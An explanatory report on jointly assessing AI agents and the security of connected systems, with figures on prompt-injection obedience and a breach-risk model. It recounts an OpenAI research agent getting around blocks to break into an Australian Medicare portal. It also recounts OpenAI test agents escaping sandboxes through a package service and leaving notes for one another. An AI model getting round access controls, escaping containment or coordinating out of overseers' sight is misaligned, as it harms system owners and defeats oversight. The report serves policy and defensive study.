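# Assessing AI agents together with the security of the systems they can reach

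## Why an agent and the systems it reaches have to be assessed together

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans steps and acts through tools such as browsers, code or business software. A chatbot can explain an invoice; an agent with the right tools can pay it. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US government's standards institute, confines its questions to agents whose actions affect "external state", meaning lasting changes outside the agent itself. Such agents are spreading. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, catalogued 177,436 publicly posted agent tools. Tools that change something, by editing a file, sending an email or moving money, made up 27% of tool use in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026. (The usage figures come from downloads, so they show what people installed,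 not what the agents then did.)

An agent does damage through other systems, so what happens depends on both what the agent tries and what those systems let it do. Different organisations are usually responsible for each. The developer builds the model or agent and tests how it behaves. The deployer puts the agent to work and decides what it can access. The system owner is responsible for a database or website that the agent can reach, and may have no relationship with the developer or the deployer. A joint assessment is a single assessment of both the agent's behaviour and the security of the systems it can reach.

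### One task, from instruction to changed record

Suppose a clerk at a furniture shop asks an agent to change a customer's delivery address. The harness, the software around the model, sends the model the clerk's request and a list of available tools. The model can only produce text, so it replies with a structured instruction that names a tool, such as a customer lookup, and fills in the fields. Software then interprets that instruction, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model works from, as *AgentBound* (2025) describes.

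The model now has the customer's number and writes another instruction, to update the address for that number. The harness passes it to the customer database under the agent's login. The database checks that this login may change addresses, changes the record and returns a confirmation, and the model tells the clerk that the job is done. Dehghantanha (2026) describes the general cycle in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, as planning, selecting a tool, executing and updating state. The agent repeats this cycle until it reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses.

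Suppose the lookup instead returns two entries for the same customer, and the model writes an instruction to delete the older one, although nobody asked it to. This is an out-of-scope action, meaning one the agent was not authorised to take, whether the cause is a misunderstanding, an attack or something more unusual. But the entry is deleted only if the harness passes the instruction on and the database accepts it.

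The instruction to delete is part of agent conduct, which is what an agent does or attempts, judged against its task and its authorisation. The database is a connected system, meaning any tool, database, service or website the agent can reach, whether or not its owner agreed to the connection. Its response depends on its security readiness, which is how well it prevents, detects, withstands and recovers from improper use. A database shows one kind of readiness if it refuses the deletion, and another if it accepts the deletion but staff can restore the entry in a minute.

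The simplest way to stop the deletion is least privilege: giving an agent only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. A login that can only edit addresses cannot delete customer records. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) identifies the source of risk as the authority an agent holds beyond the minimum for its task, and counts that excess as a risk even when the agent works as intended.

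Bad conduct can also come from outside. Prompt injection is text placed in material the agent reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. For example, a line in the customer's delivery notes could ask the agent to send her order history to an unknown address. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) calls this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker supplies the material and doesn't have to use the agent. Attackers are only part of the problem. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) tested 16 models on ordinary tasks in simulated apps with planted hazards. When text hidden in a record reached the agent, the agent obeyed it in 19.5% of runs. When the request came as a normal message from a person who had no authority over the task, the agent obeyed in 46.2% of runs.

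A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. Developers use sandboxes to watch an agent's behaviour before real systems are at stake, and deployers use them to confine agents while they work. A sandbox is itself software with its own level of security readiness, so it may fail to contain an agent.

### Three kinds of connection

A deployer's position is very different depending on whether it owns the system the agent reaches. The shop owns its customer database, but probably not the courier's booking service, and certainly not the websites the agent opens while looking up a postcode.

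| Connected system | Who can inspect it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer's own, such as the customer database | The deployer, in full | The deployer |
| A supplier's under contract, such as the courier's booking service | The supplier; the deployer only as far as the contract allows | The supplier; the deployer can adjust its own account or end the connection |
| A stranger's, reachable over the internet | Its owner; everyone else sees the public side | Its owner; the deployer can only restrict its own agent |

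A deployer that owns the systems its agent can reach can fix either the agent or the systems, whichever is cheaper. If a supplier owns the systems, the deployer has to negotiate, ideally before signing a contract. If the owner has no relationship with the deployer, the deployer can control only the agent, and the owner may not know that the agent exists. The Australian Medicare portal that an OpenAI agent got into was a system of this last kind.

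Outside parties that deal with an agent can't see much of it either. In the setting that *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) analyses, the model vendor hosts and logs the model, while the harness and tools run on the deployer's machines, where neither the vendor nor an outside party can see what happens. A website owner sees only the agent's traffic. The owner can publish a robots.txt file, which by convention lists the pages automated visitors should leave alone, but *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that browser agents often ignore it. Companies defend this by arguing that the agent acts directly for a user and so isn't a scraper. Several platforms have gone to court over the point.

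Consent is also incomplete here, because the clerk can approve everything the agent does but has no authority to approve it for the website's owner. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clearly visible effects on third parties in 30 of the items it examined, and those people rarely got notice of the action or a way to challenge it.

### Four combinations of conduct and readiness

Suppose an agent's job is to pay suppliers' invoices once a manager has approved them. If it pays only approved invoices, and the payment system compares each one with the original order, then the agent is behaving well and the system is strong. The system catches a mistyped amount before any money moves.

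An agent can also behave well while the system it reaches is weak. It may pay exactly what it should, but if its login also gives access to the payroll, a thief who steals the login can use it to pay himself. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a similar case. An intruder takes over a minor tool in a procurement agent's workflow, inherits the agent's excessive access and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent appears to have done everything.

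Suppose instead that an invoice sits unapproved past its due date and the agent tries to approve it itself. The agent has behaved badly, but the payment system is secure enough to refuse the approval and alert the finance team, so no money leaves the company. If the system accepted approvals from any login, the same agent would get the invoice paid. The invoice happens to be fraudulent, and nobody would notice until the end of the quarter.

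An agent that behaves well can have the same loss record as one that a good payment system keeps stopping. The difference matters once somebody connects the agent to another system, which may not stop it. An assessor therefore has to count attempts as well as losses. Lia and Dipta's grader, for example, flags any attempt to write to an app outside the task, whether or not the app refuses it.

### A simple model of expected breaches

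The two sides fit into one line of arithmetic:

*expected breaches = runs × share of runs with an out-of-scope attempt × chance that a system lets the attempt through*

A run is one task from start to finish, and a breach is a run in which at least one system lets an out-of-scope attempt through. Precedents for this form include *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which builds scenarios from how often someone or something starts a sequence of events, how likely the sequence is to be completed, and the resulting harm.

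As a hypothetical example, an agent that makes an out-of-scope attempt in 1 of every 1,000 runs would make 100 such attempts in 100,000 runs. If 2% of systems are weak and the agent tries one system per attempt, the expected number of breaches is 2. If it tries 20 systems per attempt, the chance that at least one is weak is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%, so about 33 of the 100 attempts would be expected to lead to a breach. The increase comes entirely from the agent's persistence in trying more systems, because the number of attempts and the share of weak systems are the same in both cases.

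| Case | Attempts | Weak systems | Systems tried per attempt | Expected breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One try | 100 | 2% | 1 | 2 |
| Persistent agent | 100 | 2% | 20 | about 33 |
| Attempts halved | 50 | 2% | 20 | about 17 |
| Weak systems halved | 100 | 1% | 20 | about 18 |
| Both halved | 50 | 1% | 20 | about 9 |

Halving the number of attempts halves the breaches, while halving the share of weak systems reduces them slightly less, because some attempts that would have reached two weak systems still reach one. With these numbers, the two remedies are almost equally effective, so the choice depends on cost and on who is able to act. If the system belongs to a third party, the deployer can only reduce the number of attempts.

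The same formula applies to the length of a run. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work at the Federal Reserve but write in their own name, give the chance of at least one harmful action over T steps as 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the chance at each step. When h is small, doubling T slightly less than doubles this chance, although they describe it as growing faster than in proportion to T. They are still right that more steps before anyone reviews the work mean more risk.

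The model doesn't include how bad each breach is. To estimate the loss, Nagaraj and Lee multiply the breach count by severity and by the number of records, accounts or dollars within reach. They reduce severity by the chance that someone detects the harm in time and can then repair it. Detection and recovery are parts of security readiness that don't affect the breach count, but they do affect the size of the loss. For some harms, such as a leaked dataset, the chance of repair is zero because nobody can recall the data.

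### Where independence fails

The 33% figure is calculated as if each system were weak or strong independently of the others and the agent picked among them without regard to weakness. An agent looking for a way in would seek out the weak ones. If it tries 200 systems, its chance of success is about 98%, and halving the share of weak systems only lowers that to about 87%. If it can recognise a weak system beforehand, it needs only one try, and it hardly matters that only 2% of systems are weak.

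Shared flaws distort an assessment in a different way, because the average number of systems opened can be a result that never occurs. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, each on 20 new systems, and keeps going after a success. If each system independently has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that lets the agent in, about 40 of the 2,000 systems will open, give or take a few. If all 2,000 run the same software, which has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that opens every one of them, the average is still 40, but there is a 98% chance that none open and a 2% chance that they all do. A plan for 40 opened systems would not fit either outcome.

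Agents also share models. Almost all those in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and Stein points out that a fault in a widely used model reaches every agent built on it. Agents that act independently can also expose their users to a common loss. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models several firms that depend on one software service, where disruption by a single agent can cost every firm income. Each firm's risk then depends partly on the other firms' agents, although this is an assumption of an economic model and not an observed rate.

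The two sides of the formula can also be correlated. A successful attack may simultaneously make an agent attempt more, suppress the alarms and widen its access. Multiplying separate averages then underestimates the expected loss. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, the expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the averages, and attacks occurred in 3% of all episodes but accounted for 98% of the worst 1%. They chose the parameters for illustration, so the simulation is better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size.

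### What each kind of test leaves unmeasured

A model evaluation, in which testers give a model tasks and grade what it does, can estimate the share of runs with an attempt, but it can easily miss rare attempts. If the model makes 1 attempt per 1,000 runs, a test of 300 runs has about a 74% chance of finding none. Testers need about 3,000 runs without an attempt to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Even that confidence is unjustified if attempts share a hidden cause or test conditions differ from those in use, as *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns about its own method. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses the problem of rare events, with forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as were tested. But sampling cannot bound the expected harm if an event too rare to detect can do unlimited damage,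 as *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) acknowledges.

The larger difficulty is that a model's attempt rate can change with its environment. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) treats safety as belonging to a model working through a particular harness in a particular environment. Lia and Dipta took tasks that agents had attempted in a clean simulated world and added text suggesting a change in an app the task didn't require. The share of runs with attempted writes outside the task's scope rose from 0.5% to 24.5%. The ranking of models also changed, with GPT-6 Astra moving from fifth in the clean world to first once all the planted hazards were present. Lia and Dipta built those hazards themselves, and placement changed some results a great deal, so the 24.5% figure doesn't predict the rate in a real office. It is still good evidence that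 a clean-world score doesn't transfer to other environments. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that agents may behave differently during an evaluation.

A penetration test assesses the system rather than the agent. The system's owner hires testers to break in, and their findings help estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds. They don't show how often an agent would make the attempt, or how many systems it would try before giving up. The test can also miss harm that involves no break-in. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an agent that installs software patches also deletes the firewall logs without bypassing any access control, because a user slipped that request into the instruction and the agent's permissions allowed it. Harm may also come from a series of permitted steps across several systems, which is an argument for rules that apply to the whole sequence.

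NIST makes roughly this distinction, separating flaws that agents share with other software, such as faulty login checks, from the risk that an uncompromised model behaves harmfully. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report wide agreement among respondents that established security principles remain relevant to agents but need adapting.

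Testing the agent and the systems separately helps, but it can miss what happens when the agent uses those systems. The model evaluators may have used a mock payment system with no weakness to find, while the penetration testers may have given up on a flaw that an agent would have exploited because it can easily make thousands of attempts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes research that matches an agent's capabilities against the risks of the environment where it will operate. A deployer can do this for its own systems by running the actual agent, with its actual permissions, against a faithful copy of them. To test a supplier's systems, it needs the supplier's cooperation. It can't inspect a stranger's website or lawfully attack it to look for weaknesses, and the website's owner, who could do both, doesn't have the agent.

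## An OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal, and the government's response

In June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was running on the open internet got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. The website gives researchers aggregate figures about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and is run by Services Australia, the federal agency that administers the scheme. Services Australia didn't know about the access for almost three months. The case is simpler than most because OpenAI both developed and deployed the agent, so only OpenAI and Services Australia controlled the relevant systems.

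### What the agent did and what it reached

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reconstructed the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then hacked into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data, between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Canberra time. Most reports give the date as 18 June, which was still the date in San Francisco.

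The portal had rejected some of the agent's requests before the break-in. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says that the agent was blocked and "found a way around those blocks". This rules out the most innocent explanation, that the files were openly available and the agent simply downloaded them. The agent's job included reading published statistics, but getting around a block was out of scope, and OpenAI has said that its models did things the company didn't intend.

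The portal was a legacy system, and the agent got in despite being refused access. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated", Information Age reported. A better-maintained website would probably have stopped such a simple intrusion, and OpenAI should have expected that an agent without the usual safeguards might carry one out.

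OpenAI said the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, and that it found no evidence the agent had reached patient records. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) describes the material as unpublished statistics and internal files, with no personal information. Services Australia checked its own logs to confirm that the agent had done only what OpenAI reported, and Albanese announced a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. But the government hasn't published the findings of its review, so what is publicly known still comes largely from OpenAI.

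Accounts differ on how many government websites were involved, partly because they count different things. As the news broke, the headline of *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) described three other systems as "potentially compromised". Albanese named three other bodies whose sites the agents may have used: the Institute of Health and Welfare, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said those contacts appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. By that account, four sites were involved and one was broken into. By October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state websites. Infobae also reports that the premier of New South Wales said an agent had got into a research database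 at the crime statistics bureau.

"Entirely normal" is also a generous description of the agent's contact with the Institute of Health and Welfare if the agent was trying to get data it wasn't supposed to have, though it may only have made an ordinary request that the site turned down. The Institute lost nothing, but an out-of-scope attempt would still be worth counting, because the same agent later broke into another site during the same task.

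### Ninety-two days to the Prime Minister's office

Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it internally by 12 August, after reviewing old runs in response to other incidents. (Infobae gives 11 August, perhaps again because of the time difference.) Services Australia hadn't found it, and Kwon agreed at the inquiry that it might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. Marles met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in September, but according to Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*, the company didn't formally tell the government until a week later.

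OpenAI sent the email at 2.42am on Thursday 10 September to an inbox where the public can report security flaws. The email was five paragraphs long, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), and Guardian Australia later reported that OpenAI had used AI to help write it. Services Australia's staff check that inbox once a day. They missed the email on Thursday and opened it on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it was sent. Validation began on Monday. On Tuesday 15 September the security team confirmed the flaw with help from its penetration testers, told the Australian Signals Directorate at 5.26pm and took the portal offline at 6pm.

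News of the incident then spread slowly through the government. Services Australia rated its impact as "low", and the agency's chief information security officer, Garrett McDonald, briefed advisers to Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, at a regular meeting on 17 September. Gallagher asked for an urgent meeting and got one the next day. Her office told the offices of Albanese, Marles and several other ministers on 19 September, nine days after the email. The National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute, which the government had launched earlier that year, also heard that day. McDonald hadn't yet contacted the institute because his team had been busy with verification and repair. A member of the minister's staff suggested that he do so early the next week, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

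| Interval | Length | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | 54 days | Either side, by monitoring |
| Internal record to email | 29 days | OpenAI |
| Email sent to email opened | about 1.5 days | OpenAI, by using another channel; Services Australia, by checking more often |
| Email opened to portal offline | about 4 days | Services Australia |
| Portal offline to the Prime Minister's office | about 4 days | Services Australia and its minister's office |

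The nine days account for little of the risk, although they attracted a lot of attention when the government released the documents. The portal stayed online for 88 days after the break-in. For 54 of those days nobody knew about the intrusion, and for another 29 only OpenAI did. Services Australia was responsible for most of the remaining five or six. The portal was already offline during the last four days in the table, so they added no exposure, but they delayed the decision to look for similar problems elsewhere.

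Services Australia took four days to close the website after opening the email, which is slow if someone hostile knows about the flaw. According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, home affairs minister Tony Burke has said that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected vulnerability and now take about 10 hours. Nobody outside OpenAI is known to have found this flaw, so the delay probably did no harm.

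The "low" rating makes sense as a measure of what was lost, and Albanese himself called the privacy consequences minor. But it does not reflect the fact that software given an ordinary research task broke into a government server without being told to, or what else an intruder might do from there. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* warns that an attacker can chain together several low-severity flaws to cause serious damage. Gallagher's briefing of 18 September stated that the breach had no regulatory implications, but less than eight weeks later the government announced a new regulator in response to it.

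### What was known about the defences

The Australian National Audit Office, which audits the federal government, had already warned Services Australia about how it handled cyber incidents. Its 2024 audit of Services Australia and AUSTRAC, the financial crime agency, found both agencies' arrangements for managing such incidents "partly effective" and neither agency well placed to keep services running or recover them after a major breach, according to Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*. Both agencies accepted the audit's recommendations.

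The audit covered how the agencies respond to incidents. It didn't assess the Medicare statistics portal, so a perfect score wouldn't have shown that the portal was hard to break into. The audit is more relevant to the slow response in September than to what happened in June. An agency with weak incident procedures might well miss an email for a day and then take four more days to tell the national cyber agency. But the audit can't establish why the response was slow, because Services Australia's acceptance of the recommendations in 2024 doesn't show how much of the work it had finished by 2026.

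The portal's age was a more direct warning sign. The Department of Home Affairs' 2026 *Policy Advisory* to all federal agencies predicts a "vulnerability storm" in which frontier AI increases the risks from known flaws, legacy systems and weak cyber hygiene. According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, Home Affairs told agencies that they didn't need the most advanced models to protect themselves, and pointed them to existing guidance such as the Essential Eight, a list of basic controls that includes prompt patching and regular backups.

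That advice describes the type of system the portal was but doesn't assess the portal itself, so it doesn't show whether Services Australia had tested the portal or knew about the flaw. But the department was worried about exactly this type of public-facing legacy system, which makes it hard to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. By 16 September, the day after they closed the portal, Services Australia's executives were looking at options for retiring it, and Gallagher asked for its data to move to data.gov.au, the government's newer platform for open data.

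The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance also advises boards to accept that internet-facing services will sometimes be briefly unavailable while staff fix flaws quickly. It tells them to make a named executive accountable for risks from AI, including the organisation's own use of it. Services Australia's executives discussed the effect of taking the portal offline before they agreed to do it. The portal is a statistics site that researchers use, so closing it on the Friday and reopening it on the Tuesday would have caused little disruption if the report had proved false.

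### A review of both sides

The government began a rapid review on 24 September, the day the news broke in Australia. The *Terms of Reference* from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) covered whether existing laws, governance and information-sharing were adequate for a cyber incident involving AI, and how to build resilient government systems.

The reviewers were to consider what AI companies should have to tell the government, how they should cooperate during an incident, and whether current offences and penalties do enough to deter one. They were also to consider who in government is responsible for what, how agencies escalate an incident, and how to strengthen departments' networks against AI. The remit also included rules for reporting incidents that AI causes and vulnerabilities that AI finds, which concerned both companies and the government.

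The review's scope was close to a joint assessment, but of institutions rather than of the agent and the portal. The terms did not require the reviewers to measure how often OpenAI's agents make such attempts, or how many government websites would fail in the same way. The review also had an obvious weakness as an inquiry into the government's own conduct, because the department ran it with several bodies that had taken part in the response, including Services Australia, whose portal had failed. Involving them made sense for speed, and they had the facts. The result would be easier to trust if the government had published the findings, but on 10 November it released only the 18 recommendations, which it accepted in full.

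#### Recommendations for AI companies

Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks AI incidents, quotes the official wording of Recommendation 3, under which the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" covering misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. Including misaligned behaviour could bring failed attempts within the reporting requirement. If OpenAI had been under such a duty, the contact with the Institute of Health and Welfare might have been reportable even though nothing was lost.

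A 48-hour deadline for notification would have cut the portal's exposure by a little under a third. If OpenAI had emailed Services Australia within 48 hours of its internal record, the email would have arrived on 14 August, 27 days earlier than it did. With the same handling afterwards, the portal would have gone offline after 61 days instead of 88. Most of those 61 days passed before anybody noticed. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that this allowed it to warn the New South Wales government of another improper access within 48 hours. Better monitoring would have reduced the exposure more than a deadline if that case is typical, but it is a single case that OpenAI described itself.

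Recommendation 4 is that the government explore options that support timely reporting of incidents and near misses, such as protections for disclosures by AI developers, modelled on the "limited use" rule in the Cyber Security Act 2024. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 28, 2024-25*, that rule restricts the sharing of information that businesses voluntarily give the National Cyber Security Coordinator, so that they are more willing to give it. The Act's contents, on the Federal Register of Legislation (2024), refer to information "voluntarily given by impacted entity". In the Medicare case, the impacted entity seems to be Services Australia, not OpenAI, which may be one reason to create a separate protection for developers.

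A company has less to fear from an intrusion if it can report it knowing that regulators won't use the report against it. But the government learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI chose to email it, and OpenAI might not have written if a rule had made that risky. Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which ran a separate inquiry, has proposed a compromise. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that, under this proposal, regulators couldn't base penalties on what a company is obliged to report to certain authorities about potential unauthorised activity, but could still investigate independently and penalise what they found.

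Recommendation 8, which made headlines, asks the Attorney-General's Department and other agencies to consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation, a standalone "failure to prevent" offence, or both. The offence would apply if a model did something harmful and its developer had not taken "reasonable steps" to stop it. Because the offence would punish the lack of precautions, prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that anyone at the company intended the harm. Burke justified the proposal by saying that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

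It isn't clear whether the June Medicare breach would have broken the proposed laws, and Prime Minister Albanese didn't directly answer when reporters asked. The agent ran on the live internet without its usual safeguards, and nobody noticed the intrusion for 54 days, which doesn't look like taking reasonable steps. But Albanese has called the consequences minor, and a court might require more harm than that.

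#### Recommendations for government agencies

The second Head Topics report and its companion describe a recommendation to clarify what government agencies must do when they learn of a vulnerability or incident, including when they must escalate it. Services Australia, for example, took four days after opening the email to tell the Australian Signals Directorate. Clearer rules could also have settled when to call the AI Safety Institute. Marles said another central recommendation was for Australia to engage with the companies that build frontier AI.

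These changes would speed up the response to an email, but they wouldn't have helped Services Australia notice the agent in June. Detection depends on the systems themselves, which the government is examining separately. Home Affairs has told every federal department and agency to check its IT, especially legacy technology, for weaknesses that AI could exploit. According to Playtech's *După incidentul OpenAI, sistemele informatice intră sub lupă*, which relays ABC News, agencies must finish checking the "Systems of Government Significance" by the end of 2026 and the rest by the end of March 2027.

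That order is sensible if the aim is to protect the most valuable systems first. But the agent broke into a standalone portal of aggregate statistics, which would probably be in the later group. It went there because the portal held figures relevant to its question. Unlike a deliberate attacker, who may seek out the government's most significant systems, an agent on a research task may end up at any website with the right data.

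### What has become law

None of the new duties was law at the start of December 2026. Some of the confusion comes from the word "accept", because a government that accepts a recommendation to consider an offence has promised only to consider one. Several headlines reported that Australia would create criminal penalties. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) was more careful, noting that the published recommendations set no reporting rule and no start date.

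However, Albanese has gone further than the recommendation on reporting. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, he told journalists that companies would have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and that a new AI safety regulator would be able to impose "significant penalties". Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* also describes the AI safety rules and the regulator as confirmed plans, and the criminal offence as still under consideration.

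| Measure | Who it applies to | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limited-use rule for information given voluntarily after a cyber incident | Organisations affected by an incident | Law since 2024 |
| Time-bound incident reporting | AI companies | Recommended for consideration; Albanese has promised to make it mandatory |
| Protection for timely reports | AI developers and others | Government to explore options |
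| "Failure to prevent" offence | AI developers | Government to consider options |
| AI safety regulator with penalties | AI companies | Announced |
| Clearer escalation expectations | Government agencies | Accepted |
| Check of IT systems | Government agencies | Ordered, with deadlines in 2026 and 2027 |

The planned duties are part of a wider package, the Australian AI Standards. Bot Mutiny lists six obligations that the government is considering for AI companies. They would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks from their models, notify the government rapidly of incidents, allow independent evaluation, publish their safety frameworks, and respond as standards change. The independent evaluation is of the companies' models, so an evaluator could comply fully with the list without examining any website that an agent might reach.

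The government has slightly delayed its legislation. In September, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for the digital economy, wanted bills to reach parliament by the end of the year and become law early in 2027. In November, Albanese said the legislation would reach parliament in 2027, but that the national standards, which would set out how companies must notify the government, were still due by the end of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome a duty to report, and OpenAI acknowledged that it currently decides for itself whether to tell anyone.

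The parliamentary committee's final report adds 46 recommendations, which don't bind the government either. Piper Alderman, a law firm, highlights the proposal for evaluators to work inside AI companies with "employee-like access". Companies that train their models abroad could meet this requirement through the network of AI safety institutes in other countries. This matters for Australia because the agent in the Medicare case belonged to a company based in San Francisco, and an Australian regulator would have had little chance of examining it before it reached the portal.

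Whether OpenAI broke existing law is also unsettled. The second Head Topics report describes the access as not "breaking any current law", but the evidence it gives doesn't establish that. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so they haven't cleared OpenAI.

### Who should answer for the breach

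Jha (2026), in *What does the OpenAI Medicare hack reveal about Australia's cyber security?*, asked soon after the news broke who is responsible for keeping government systems secure. Most of the official response has focused on OpenAI. The government called the incident unacceptable and the company's disclosure inadequate. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable because, he argues, it is almost impossible to fine such wealthy companies enough.

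Kwon apologised to the inquiry and said that the company's response "was not good enough". He also suggested that Australian organisations put more money or effort into "website safeguards", because people with bad intentions will use agents too. In its October policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI called more generally for governments to require developers, companies that host models, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control.

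Applied to June, OpenAI's own principle is quite hard on OpenAI, even though it can sound like an attempt to shift the blame and the company does have an interest in spreading responsibility. OpenAI controlled the agent, its internet access and the monitoring of the run. Services Australia controlled the portal, its logs and the inbox. OpenAI could not have repaired the portal, and Services Australia could not have restrained an agent it didn't know about. Either could have prevented the breach alone, so neither can excuse itself by blaming the other.

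The two remedies also protect different organisations. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents. A better-behaved agent, or one with tighter limits on its access, would have spared many of them, while better security at the Medicare portal would have spared only Services Australia. However, a secure portal would also keep out human criminals and other companies' agents, which changes at OpenAI would not stop. Kwon's advice is therefore sound preparation for the next intruder but a weaker answer to this incident, because the agent had already failed to get non-public data from one website and moved on to another. Until most sites are as secure as the Institute's apparently was, strengthening one may only change which site the agent gets into.

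It seems better for a regulator to judge a developer on its agent's attempt and the precautions the developer took, and to judge the website's owner separately on its security. A developer would argue for a smaller penalty if the website was badly maintained, since the damage depended partly on the owner. But a smaller penalty would reward finding weak targets, which are the easiest to find and often belong to the organisations least able to defend themselves. The "reasonable steps" wording in Recommendation 8 would allow a regulator to judge the developer separately, because it concerns what the developer did. For owners, the government has announced deadlines and clearer expectations for its agencies, but the penalties Albanese described are for AI companies. The government also owns the portal that failed, so it has an interest in who is blamed.

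The proposed offence, as now worded, applies to the company that developed the model. In this case OpenAI was also the deployer, so it both trained the model and decided to let it operate freely on the internet. If another business had rented the model, removed the restrictions on its access and set it the same task, that business would have made the most important decision, but the offence would not obviously apply to it.

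## Breaches during AI companies' own tests: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing old runs after earlier incidents. The best documented of those incidents began in one of its own security tests. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that should have had no internet access took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, Meta and Google have since disclosed incidents in their own tests.

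OpenAI developed and deployed the agents, as it did in the Medicare case. This time it also owned the test environment, the first system the agents had to get through.

### A test with the safeguards off

The test, ExploitGym, is a set of 898 tasks. Each one gives an agent a piece of software with a particular flaw, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. OpenAI explains in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that it runs the test without the filters that block dangerous hacking in its public products, to measure the most a model can do. A developer needs to know that to choose safeguards. But with the filters off, preventing harm depends almost entirely on the environment that contains the agents.

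OpenAI gave each agent its own sandbox with no direct connection to the internet. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which could fetch packages from outside. The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. Even a perfect sandbox wouldn't have isolated them, because they were allowed to use a shared service that could reach the internet.

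Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI risk. OpenAI invited them to examine how the agents behaved.

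### Two months of warnings

The first relevant attempt came on 8 May, during training. OpenAI had unintentionally given an agent an impossible task, because the spreadsheet it had to complete depended on online files it couldn't open. The agent went out of scope by trying to reach the internet through the package service, the same one the agents used to get out in July, but it failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in the service asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and started writing their own.

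| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Let its research runs continue |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | The package service had crashed under the agents' activity, and responders found that an intruder had administrator control | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
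| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own infrastructure | Began stopping the runs five and a half hours later |

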